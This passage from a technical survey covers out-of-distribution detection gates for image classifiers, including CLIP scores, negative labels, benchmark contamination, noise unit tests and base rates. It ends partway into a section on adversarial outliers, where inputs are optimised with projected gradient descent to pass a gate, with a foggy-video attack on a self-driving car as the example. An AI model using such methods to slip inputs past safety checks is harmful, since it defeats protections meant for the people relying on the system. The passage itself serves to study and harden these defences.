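In CLIP, a matching image and text typically have a similarity of about 0.3, and an unrelated pair about 0.1. With $\tau = 1$, which Ming and colleagues mostly used, a cat photograph with similarities of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.10 to "dog" gets a score of only 0.55. With K classes, all scores lie just above 1/K, and so does the threshold, which was about 0.011 in one test with 100 classes.

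De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, show what the formula measures at such a high temperature:

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\Big(\max_k s_k(x) - \text{mean}_k\, s_k(x)\Big)$$

MCM ranks images almost exactly as LogitGap does, by how far the best match exceeds the rest. On ImageNet, it let through 42.7% of irrelevant images at the usual 95% threshold, compared with 69.1% for the highest similarity alone. With 1,000 class names, almost any picture comes fairly close to one of them, so a high top similarity is weak evidence that the picture belongs to any of the classes. But like MSP, MCM ignores the overall level of the similarities.

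MCM worked very well on narrow tasks. With 196 models of car as the classes, it accepted 0.08% of the plants, scenes and textures in the test. Ming and colleagues also chose ten ImageNet classes and used 20 similar ones as the irrelevant inputs, for example wolves against dogs. MCM accepted 5.0% of these, while the Mahalanobis score on CLIP's image features accepted 78.3%. MCM accepted far more OOD images that were unlike the classes as the number of classes grew, from 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes to 32.6% with 100 and 42.7% with all 1,000. Classifiers trained from scratch, by contrast, tend to have more trouble when there are few classes.

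It is less clear that the words are responsible. Ming and colleagues also trained an ordinary output layer on the image features of a larger CLIP, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%. The new classifier accepted 29.4% of irrelevant images with the energy score and 53.7% with the softmax confidence, compared with 38.2% for MCM on the same model. Good pretrained features therefore help a gate even without class names, but how well it works depends on the score.

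### When nobody knows the training distribution

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training images, but 400 million pictures from the web must include many airplanes, wolves and cartoon cats. An airplane photograph is therefore probably in-distribution for CLIP, and a perfect OOD detector would accept it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the training data included a particular kind of image, and a test on "unseen" classes may well use classes, or even photographs, that CLIP was trained on.

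An airplane image is still irrelevant to a cat and dog classifier, even if CLIP saw airplanes during pretraining. Ming and colleagues therefore define OOD by the task's class names rather than by the pretraining data. Later work on image-text models has mostly followed them, so "OOD" in these papers usually means what this report calls irrelevant.

A class name can still be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. The developer has to reword such names, but can do so without knowing anything about the training data.

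### Words for everything else

MCM compares an image only with the classes of the task. If the model also knows the word "airplane", a gate can check whether that word fits better. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, do this on a large scale. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and keeps the 10,000 whose text embeddings lie farthest from the class names. With these as negative labels $n_1, \dots, n_M$, the score is

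$$s_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k(x)/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{s_{n_m}(x)/\tau}}.$$

The negative labels act as a background class that requires no image collection. The numerator sums over all the task's classes, so an image that fits both "husky" and "malamute" isn't penalised for the tie, as it would be under MSP.

Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why so many negative labels are needed. Suppose each label independently matches 1% of relevant images and 1.2% of irrelevant ones, and the gate counts the matches. With 100 labels, the average counts are 1 and 1.2, and the AUROC is only about 0.55. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 120, and the AUROC rises to about 0.91. In practice, the matches are not independent. A picture that matches "canoe" will probably match "kayak" too, so extra labels help less than the model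 predicts. Extra labels also give a relevant image more chances to match one by accident. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting the labels into groups and averaging the groups' scores.

On the usual ImageNet benchmark of plants, scenes and textures, NegLabel accepted an average of 25.4% of irrelevant images, with an AUROC of 0.942. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, with a larger CLIP, NegLabel accepted 1.1% of the iNaturalist photographs but 40.5% of the textures. The paper claims a further improvement from choosing the negative labels differently.

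Two other papers also change how the labels are chosen. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) criticises NegLabel for comparing texts with texts when the gate later compares images with texts. *TINS* (2026) instead averages the embeddings of some training images from each class and picks words that lie far from those averages. Jiang and colleagues had rejected using images because a zero-shot task has none. TINS therefore loses part of the appeal of a method that needs only class names.

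#### The missing neighbour

Choosing words far from the class names has a serious drawback, because it tends to exclude the words that best describe unfamiliar inputs resembling a class. Suppose a wolf photograph has similarities of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.20 to "cat", and NegLabel's 10,000 words each have a similarity of 0.15. With $\tau = 0.01$, the temperature NegLabel uses, the gate's score is 0.94, so it probably accepts the photograph. Adding the single word "wolf", with a similarity of 0.31, lowers the score to 0.02. But NegLabel would be unlikely to pick "wolf", because it is close to "dog".

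In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested this on 655 difficult images from ImageNet's own validation set. Each had an ImageNet label but showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a freshwater fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". They ran eight image-text models with several lists of negative labels. For one list, they asked a GPT model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 names. Another contained the 522 correct names of the things in the test images. The table gives the percentage of irrelevant images that the models accepted.

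| Model | No negative labels (best score) | WordNet words | GPT's close relatives | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 63.3 | 21.5 |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5 | 71.1 | 53.6 | 8.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8 | 68.9 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| Average of eight models | 77.8 | 74.6 | 58.6 | 13.8 |

The close relatives helped every model far more than WordNet's distant words. Combining the two lists made almost no difference on these images (58.8% on average), although it helped on some other datasets. No developer can use the approach in the last column, because it requires knowing what the irrelevant inputs will be. Its results show that the embeddings of the better models contain nearly all the information needed, and that most of the failures come from lacking the right word.

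These images are among the hardest anyone could choose, because people approved their wrong labels when ImageNet was made. More than half show something closely related to the labelled class, such as a different breed or species. A gate that accepts half of them may do much better on ordinary inputs. The researchers started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling had assigned to no class, and decided that 962 of them did show an ImageNet class. They couldn't settle on a label for another 980. Relevance is clearly defined here, but even trained people using reverse image search can't always judge it.

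#### Other tasks, other gates

Most of these methods were developed on ImageNet, and their rankings don't carry over to other tasks. De la Jara and colleagues used CLIP to compare seven gates on 17 relevant datasets. Every gate failed badly on at least one dataset, and even the gate with the best worst-case result accepted 89% of irrelevant images on its worst dataset. NegLabel did better than MCM by 13.1 percentage points on ImageNet, but worse by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 on MNIST. The words NegLabel selected overlapped by about 90% from one dataset to the next, and words that suit photographs of objects apparently work poorly for handwritten digits.

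The ranking of gates without negative labels also changed between datasets. On photographs of 200 bird species, the gate based on top similarity accepted 2% of irrelevant images and MCM accepted 23%, whereas MCM did better on ImageNet. On satellite images, MCM was close to chance. No class name matches a satellite image sharply, so the best match's lead over the others carries almost no information.

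De la Jara and colleagues propose to keep both kinds of evidence. Their gate takes an existing score, a measure of how well the best class matches, and a measure of how far that class stands out. It converts each into a percentile among ordinary relevant images and uses the lowest of the three. An image at the 90th, 80th and 3rd percentiles scores 3 and would usually be rejected. In their tests, the gate cut the average share of irrelevant images that MCM accepted from 42.6% to 30.5%. The gate needs a sample of relevant images, but not their labels.

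### Does scale settle the problem?

If a classifier's features lack information that a gate needs, a larger model trained on more varied images should capture more of it. Li and colleagues tested this on twelve models, with ImageNet as the relevant data and ImageNet-OOD as the irrelevant data. The largest was the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, which has about a billion parameters and learned from unlabelled web images. Even for this model, the oracle, trained on examples of both kinds, had an error (one minus the AUROC) of more than 5%, which means it ranked an irrelevant image above a relevant one in more than one pair in 20. They describe the improvement with scale on such near-OOD data as extremely slow.

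The best practical gate did considerably worse than the oracle at every size. Here too, using OOD images to choose the Mahalanobis score's feature directions closed much of the gap. As with the negative labels, the largest models seem to contain most of the information, but the gate can't extract it without examples of what to reject.

Newer models do better on the standard tests. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on EVA02-L, a 305-million-parameter classifier pretrained on a larger set of images. With the best score for each dataset, it accepted 1.2% of iNaturalist's plants and 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD. The ResNet-50 in Li's experiments accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD with MSP. Some of the improvement comes from picking the best of 21 scores after seeing the results, which a developer can't do, but a drop this large is hard to explain without better features.

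On the 655 difficult images, scale helped much less. A ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters accepted 80.2% of them, and DINOv3-7B, with 6.7 billion, accepted 64.4%. EVA02-L accepted 65.0% with a twentieth of DINOv3-7B's parameters. All three figures use the best of the 21 scores.

Among the image-text models in the table, moving from CLIP-B/16 to SigLIP2-g cut the share accepted from 87.0% to 71.8% without negative labels, and from 33.6% to 6.0% with the correct names. Stronger models are much better at recognising a Denison barb when given the name, but only slightly better at detecting that a picture of one belongs to none of the 1,000 classes.

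This weakens Li's argument about features more than it weakens their conclusion. It also suggests that a developer who can guess that users of a pet classifier will photograph foxes and soft toys can add those words in a minute, without collecting pictures. For autonomous driving, such a list will always be incomplete.

### Questions that do not fit the picture

Many developers now give an image to a model that writes its answer in words, along with a question and perhaps a list of options. Such a model doesn't have to pick one of K labels, because it can write "none of these". Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested whether models actually do so. They turned an existing set of multiple-choice questions about images into 2,095 unsolvable ones in three ways:

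- In 820 questions they removed the correct option, as in a picture of a cat with the options "dog", "horse" and "cow".
- In 919 they swapped in the options of an unrelated question, such as days of the week.
- In 356 they swapped the image, so that a question about the colour of a train might come with the picture of the cat.

Their main measure, dual accuracy, counts a success only when the model answers the original question correctly and declines the unsolvable version. A model that always or never declines therefore scores zero. They tested each model with no hint, with an extra option such as "none of the above", and with an instruction that explained when to choose it. The column for the original questions gives ordinary accuracy, which is the highest dual accuracy a model could reasonably reach.

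| Change | Model | Original questions | No hint | Extra option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option removed | LLaVA-1.5 | 74.4 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| Correct option removed | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 | 53.2 | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Correct option removed | GPT-4V | 80.0 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 56.1 |
| Image swapped | LLaVA-1.5 | 68.8 | 0.0 | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Image swapped | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 80.9 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 72.5 |
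| Image swapped | GPT-4V | 75.3 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 57.9 |

With no hint, LLaVA-1.5 almost never declined correctly, although it answered about 70% of the original questions. Telling models that they may decline had uneven results. An extra option for declining greatly improved LLaVA-1.5's performance but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score by 23 points when the correct answer was missing. GPT-4V did slightly worse on swapped images with either hint than with none. Training on unsolvable examples also helped, but less for small models and for questions whose correct option was missing.

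These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. *CLIP-UP* (2025) adds a separate check, of the older kind, before the newer kind of model. It uses CLIP's embeddings of the image and the question to detect pairs that don't belong together. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests how well models judge how far a task shown in an image has progressed, and includes cases where the image and the demonstration show different objects. Prompting the models to reason before answering helped most of them recognise these cases substantially better, especially when the demonstration was in words.

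### Requests and questions in text

Text classifiers had the same difficulty well before chatbots became common. A bank's assistant sorts each request into an intent, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card, but some requests fit none of them. The standard test is CLINC150, from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019). It has 22,500 requests across 150 intents and 1,200 that are out of scope. Classifiers at the time did well on the 150 intents but struggled to identify out-of-scope requests. "Out of scope" here is close to "irrelevant". The scope depends on what the assistant can do, so a request to check a balance is in scope even if it uses unfamiliar slang.

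A general language model has no fixed list of intents, so the question is whether it should answer at all. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstaining. Some questions have no known answer, some leave out necessary details, and others rest on a false premise or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training targets.

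This benchmark tests more than whether a question is relevant. "Who will win the election in 2050?" is a valid question that nobody can answer yet, so abstaining on it is closer to Chow's rule than to rejecting an airplane. Abstaining on a question with a false premise is more like rejecting the airplane, because no answer of the expected kind is correct.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. Image-text models fail similarly when they accept a fish despite having the information to reject it. The reasoning models likely fail because most problems used to train reasoning have a correct answer, so the training rewards finding one and rarely rewards stopping. *PROGRESSLM*'s improvement doesn't contradict this, because it came from prompting existing models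 to reason, without further training.

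## Testing on noise and unrelated datasets

Almost every AUROC and FPR@95 figure for a gate comes from the same kind of test. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, say ImageNet, and hold back some of its images. They run the gate on those images and on images from other datasets, such as Textures, and measure how well its scores separate the two groups. Every ImageNet image counts as one to accept and every other image as one to reject, so nobody has to judge images individually.

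This assumes that an image's source determines whether it is relevant. The assumption is safe for noise but often fails for collections of photographs, in some cases for more than half of the images.

### OpenOOD

For years, researchers chose their own datasets for each paper. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared the settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark fixes the data for four tasks and includes code for 40 methods.

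| Relevant data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet. SSB-hard contains the "hard" new classes that Vaze and colleagues chose, Places365 contains scenes, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that human labellers judged to be outside ImageNet's classes.

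For the CIFAR tasks, the developers sorted the sets into near and far by content. ImageNet's classes cover too much for this, so they looked at how well existing gates did on each set and called the difficult ones near. Near OOD data are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the developers defined "near".

Many gates have adjustable settings, such as a temperature, and several well-known papers chose theirs using the same outliers as in the final test. A developer can't do that, and the best settings vary with the outliers. When Li and colleagues picked feature directions that suited ImageNet-OOD, detection of textures got worse. OpenOOD v1.5 also provides separate outliers for tuning, from categories that don't appear in the test. It keeps the categories of training outliers out of the test too, because in the first version the two overlapped, which turned the task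 into ordinary supervised classification.

The tuning and test outliers are separated by category but can share a source. On ImageNet, the tuning outliers are 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far test sets. On CIFAR, they come from Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets. A setting that suits the style of these collections may do less well on pictures from other sources.

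The table gives AUROC for some of the gates that Zhang and colleagues tested. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH removes many feature values and rescales the rest.

| Gate | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
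| OpenMax | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the best of these gates on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it beats MSP by ten points on far data but by only two on near data. The study's highest result on near data, 0.822, came from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which distorts the training images. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer did not clearly improve results, and ASH and ReAct did much worse on transformers.

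Newer figures are better, mostly because the networks have improved. Rozumnyi and colleagues' 2026 figure, 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD, came from applying the best of 21 scores to a large pretrained classifier.

Before comparing two papers, a reader has to check which definition of FPR@95 each one uses. OpenOOD treats irrelevant inputs as the positive class, so its FPR@95 is the share of relevant inputs that the gate rejects when it rejects 95% of the irrelevant ones. This can differ a lot from the usual figure. In the toy example with ten scores, the usual figure was 17% when the tester counted the cartoon cat as OOD. Under OpenOOD's definition it is 50%, because a threshold that rejects the wolf also rejects two of the four photographs.

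### Relevant images in the outlier sets

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each of eleven collections that researchers had used as outliers for ImageNet. They counted the images that showed something from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases.

| Outlier set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
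| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 categories dropped from ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to a category that overlaps with an ImageNet class. For instance, Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". Others happen to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plate in a photograph of a table knife or a plane in a picture of the sky. Comparing category names can reveal overlapping categories, but not these incidental objects.

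To get difficult outliers, ImageNet-O's makers kept images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. A network can be confident because it has correctly recognised something, so this selection probably favoured images that contain a class the network was trained on.

The errors do more than add noise to the results. Let $c$ be the share of the outlier set that is really relevant, $a$ the share of those images that the gate accepts, and $f$ the share of truly irrelevant images that it accepts. The test then reports

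$$\text{FPR@95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f.$$

Suppose $c = 0.6$, roughly the figure for Places. A gate that accepts 95% of the relevant images and 20% of the irrelevant ones has a reported FPR@95 of 65%. A worse gate that misses many background objects might accept 60% of the relevant images and 40% of the irrelevant ones, which gives a reported FPR@95 of 52%. The second gate appears better even though it accepts twice as many irrelevant images, and its reported rate is lower than the 57% a perfect gate would get.

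Bitterwolf and colleagues found supposedly out-of-distribution test pictures that contain an ImageNet class. One picture of a flying fox, a large bat, has oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the test counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its gate rejected the picture, which the test counted as correct. When the researchers removed such pictures from the Species sample, the FPR@95 of a vision transformer fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis score. Over 85% of one strong gate's supposed errors on Species were pictures that contained an ImageNet class.

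This changes the interpretation of some earlier results. Vaze and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.787 for a ResNet-50 on SSB-easy. If the network had scored the relevant 53% of that set like ordinary ImageNet pictures, the AUROC on them would have been 0.5, and the overall AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.73. It must have scored many of them lower than ordinary ImageNet pictures, and those lower scores counted as successes. Bitterwolf and colleagues also report that the "striped" pictures from Textures often show zebras, so the near-chance results of Li and colleagues on that category are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seemed.

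### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult outlier set requires looking at every image. An automatic filter good enough to do the job would already have solved the problem the set is meant to pose. Their own set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and the researchers checked each image themselves. Since few people can remember 1,000 class names, they displayed a network's five best guesses next to each picture as a reminder. They removed anything ambiguous.

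They also had to decide what ImageNet's labels mean. ImageNet lists several names for its orangutan class, including the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan doesn't fit that name but fits "orangutan", so they didn't allow it as an outlier. They allowed the northern elephant seal because it has no external ears and so isn't a sea lion.

The best gate tested on NINCO was the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,800 classes. Averaged over the 64 classes, it accepted 27.5% of the irrelevant images, while MSP on the same network accepted 51.9%. On a ResNet-50 without the extra pretraining, Mahalanobis did worse than MSP, accepting 85.9% of the images compared with 72.4%.

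The average of 27.5% covers a wide range of results. The gate accepted none of the California pitcher plants, but 84% of the donuts, which the network often took for bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it took for sea lions. People recognize donuts easily but also have trouble with fur seals, though a similar network trained with ImageNet-21K's labels correctly identified 92% of the fur seals. Because results vary this much, Bitterwolf and colleagues ask researchers to publish them for each class. A developer whose users photograph pastries, for example, will care about the result for donuts but not the one for fur seals.

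NINCO is small, with at most 176 images in a class, and its makers chose the classes for difficulty and variety, so an average over them doesn't predict a classifier's error rate in deployment. ImageNet-OOD is larger, and Liang and colleagues describe it as a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes.

### Telling collections apart

A clean outlier set can still give a misleading result if the gate responds to superficial differences between the datasets, as the networks trained on OpenImages outliers apparently did. OpenOOD v1.5 excludes resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, two popular outlier sets, because resizing left obvious artifacts that made detection trivial.

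Ahmed and Courville objected in 2020 that testing one dataset against another measures the wrong thing, since the outliers that matter in practice differ from the known classes in meaning. The natural remedy is to split a single dataset, as Vaze and colleagues did with CIFAR-10, so that both parts come from the same source. Zhang and colleagues agree that such splits suit the study of near-OOD data, but point out that they leave very few classes in each part. As a compromise, each near-OOD group in OpenOOD includes one dataset from the same source as the in-distribution data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images, and SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K.

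Training on outliers can make a network more likely to learn these superficial differences. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that networks trained this way overfit to the training outliers and then do badly on outliers from an unfamiliar source. They use the SCOOD benchmark, whose unlabelled training collection mixes images from the known classes with irrelevant ones, so recognising that an image comes from the collection does not help a network identify it as an outlier.

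Peng and colleagues use the energy score with two thresholds to separate unlabelled images that belong to the network's classes from those that don't. Images that score above the upper threshold join the training set under the label the network predicts, images below the lower one serve as outliers, and training ignores those in between. Peng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, which sorted every image into one of two groups. The sorting can still be wrong because it depends on the network's own score. If a network for cats and dogs gives an airplane a high energy score and the label "dog", the airplane becomes a training example of a dog.

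#### Changing the look and keeping the meaning

OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test also checks whether the gate accepts relevant images that differ from the training data. It adds three datasets to the images that the gate should accept: ImageNet-C, with blur and other corruptions; ImageNet-R, with pictures in other styles; and ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs for the same classes. The irrelevant datasets stay the same. Of these tests, it comes closest to measuring relevance, because it requires the gate to accept a cartoon cat.

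On ImageNet-1K, MSP's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near data and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far data. Most of the other gates also lost more than ten points on near data. MOS, which arranges the classes in groups, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. The gates had been detecting changes in appearance as well as in meaning, and both raise their scores on the standard test.

The drop isn't entirely a failure, because the classifier was only 54% accurate on this wider set of relevant images, compared with 76% on ordinary ones. If it would have labelled a cartoon cat a teapot, rejecting the cartoon spares the user a wrong answer. The full-spectrum test counts that rejection as an error, although it is correct under Chow's rule.

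### Noise and the unit tests

With noise there is no dispute about relevance, since static contains no plates or zebras. It is also free and comes in several kinds:

- **Uniform noise.** Each colour value of each pixel is an independent random number between 0 and 1.
- **Gaussian noise.** The values scatter around mid-grey. Unlike the noise that Goodfellow and colleagues used, current versions cut off anything outside the valid range.
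- **Rademacher noise.** Each value is either 0 or 1, at random.
- **Shuffled pixels.** The pixels of a real photograph appear in random order, so the colours are natural but the arrangement is not.
- **Smoothed noise.** This is blurred static with the contrast stretched.

A gate can reject ordinary static just because its neighbouring pixels are unrelated, so testers blur the noise to relate each pixel to its neighbours. Blurring also reduces the contrast. A Gaussian blur with a width of 10 pixels lowers the standard deviation of uniform noise from 0.29 to about 0.008, leaving an almost flat grey. Testers therefore stretch the result until it again runs from 0 to 1, which produces soft patches of colour.

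Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled 17 of these synthetic tests with 400 images each. They call them unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on each part of a program. Besides noise, the tests include stripes and plain black, white, grey and coloured images. A real system may well receive a black or white image, such as from a camera with a covered lens or a broken sensor. A gate fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

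The table gives the percentage of images accepted on NINCO and on four of the unit tests. The cosine score compares the direction of an image's features with that of each class mean and ignores their length.

| Network | Gate | NINCO | Black | White | Horizontal stripes | Rademacher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained | MSP | 51.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | ViM | 32.6 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
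| Vision transformer, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 27.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | MSP | 47.2 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | ViM | 41.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 41.2 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | MSP | 64.7 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Mahalanobis | 65.8 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Cosine | 61.3 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 0 |

ViM, Mahalanobis and a variant of Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, although they were among the better detectors on real photographs. The cosine score failed several tests on only 7 networks. Perhaps an empty image produces short feature vectors that lie at a moderate distance from every class mean. The image would then have an ordinary Mahalanobis score but an unusual score on a measure based on direction, such as cosine. Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't test this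 explanation.

Similar tests can have opposite results. The pretrained ConvNeXt with ViM accepted only 0.5% of images filled with a single random colour, but it accepted every all-black and all-white image. A tester who tried only random colours would have missed this failure, which is the one most likely to occur in practice.

A gate that passes the unit tests can still fail on photographs. MCM on a large CLIP passed all 17, never accepting more than 5% of the images, but it accepted 67.1% of NINCO. Static differs from photographs in nearly every measurable way, and a gate needs to respond to only one of these differences, whereas separating a fur seal from a sea lion requires responding to the few details that differ. Noise tests are useful for finding faults, such as accepting black images, but a good result on them is almost no evidence of how a gate will perform on near OOD data. The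 tests also draw their images at random, so they don't show whether someone could find noise that the gate accepts by searching for it.

### The effect of the training recipe

Most comparisons of gates use networks trained in one standard way. *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the 2026 study of 56 differently trained ResNet-50s, shows how much the results depend on the training method. It used OpenOOD's near and far sets for ImageNet, the unit tests, and an "extreme" group of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Fashion-MNIST is an odd choice of outlier because ImageNet also has classes for sandals and running shoes.

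The standard ResNet-50 is 76.2% accurate. Among less accurate versions, detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated). Most of these networks had trained on adversarial examples, which lowers accuracy, so the rise may reflect that kind of training more than accuracy in general. Among versions at or above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08. This decline is so slight that it is safer to conclude that extra accuracy from a better training recipe does not improve detection.

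Contamination of the test sets could explain only part of this decline, because the same rise and fall appeared on the unit tests, which contain no objects. In SSB-hard and Textures, more accurate networks recognise more of the relevant objects and are marked down for it. The study also points to strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images. Regularisation of this kind squeezes the features together and narrows the range of the top logits, so that relevant and irrelevant images overlap more.

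Among the gates, ReAct and SCALE (a relative of ASH) did markedly worse on the more accurate networks. GEN, which uses the class probabilities, did only slightly worse, and KL-matching, which compares those probabilities with a typical pattern for each class, did no worse. A ranking of gates on the standard network may therefore not hold for the network a developer uses. In OpenOOD's results on ImageNet-200, for example, training with RegMixup, which adds blended images, raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3% and the near AUROC of MSP from 0.833 to 0.841, but lowered that of ASH from 0.824 to 0.794.

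### When irrelevant inputs are rare

OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test has 45,000 relevant images and 49,000 irrelevant ones from SSB-hard alone. Few real systems receive more irrelevant inputs than relevant ones. AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on the proportion, so you can't tell from either how a gate will perform when irrelevant inputs are rare.

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1% are irrelevant, and its gate has an FPR@95 of 60%, close to the average that Li and colleagues found for several scores on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of relevant inputs:

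| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 940,500 | 49,500 | 990,000 |
| Irrelevant | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 946,500 | 53,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 53,500 rejections, or 7.5%, are correct. The gate wrongly rejects the other 49,500 inputs while lowering the share of irrelevant inputs among those it accepts from 1% to 0.63%. If half of the inputs were irrelevant, 89% of the gate's rejections at the same threshold would be correct.

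If, following Chow, a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs $d$, the gate is worthwhile only when $d$ is below about 0.075, because it prevents 4,000 wrong labels on irrelevant inputs but makes 53,500 rejections. This calculation ignores any relevant inputs that the gate rejects and the classifier would have mislabelled.

Even a gate that caught all 10,000 irrelevant inputs would still reject 49,500 relevant ones at the same threshold, so only 17% of its rejections would be right. The 95% in FPR@95 is a convention for comparing gates, and a developer who expects few irrelevant inputs will want a much lower threshold. If the gate accepted 99.9% of relevant inputs, it would reject only 990 of them, and about half of its rejections would be right even if it caught only a tenth of the irrelevant inputs. Published tables rarely show how many irrelevant inputs a gate catches at a threshold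 that low.

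## Irrelevant inputs built to be accepted

Tests on noise and ready-made datasets show how a gate handles inputs that nobody designed to get past it. Someone who wants the gate to accept an irrelevant input can build an adversarial outlier by starting from an input the gate rejects and repeatedly adjusting it to raise its score.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down when its gate rejects the camera image because of fog. An attacker who could alter the video feed might search for changes that make the foggy images pass as ordinary ones, and the car would keep its speed. A system can do much the same calculation without an attacker, as in Yudkowsky's example of one that looks for whatever its classifier rates most highly as a burrito.

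### The attack and its reverse

Let $x$ be an irrelevant image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let the budget $\epsilon$ be the most by which the attacker may change any one value. The attack looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} s(x + \delta),$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. It succeeds if the new score is above the threshold $\tau$. The reverse attack starts from a relevant image and minimises the score, so that the gate rejects a perfectly good photograph of a cat.

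The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel value, moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that helps, and pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its starting point. To raise the score, the step is

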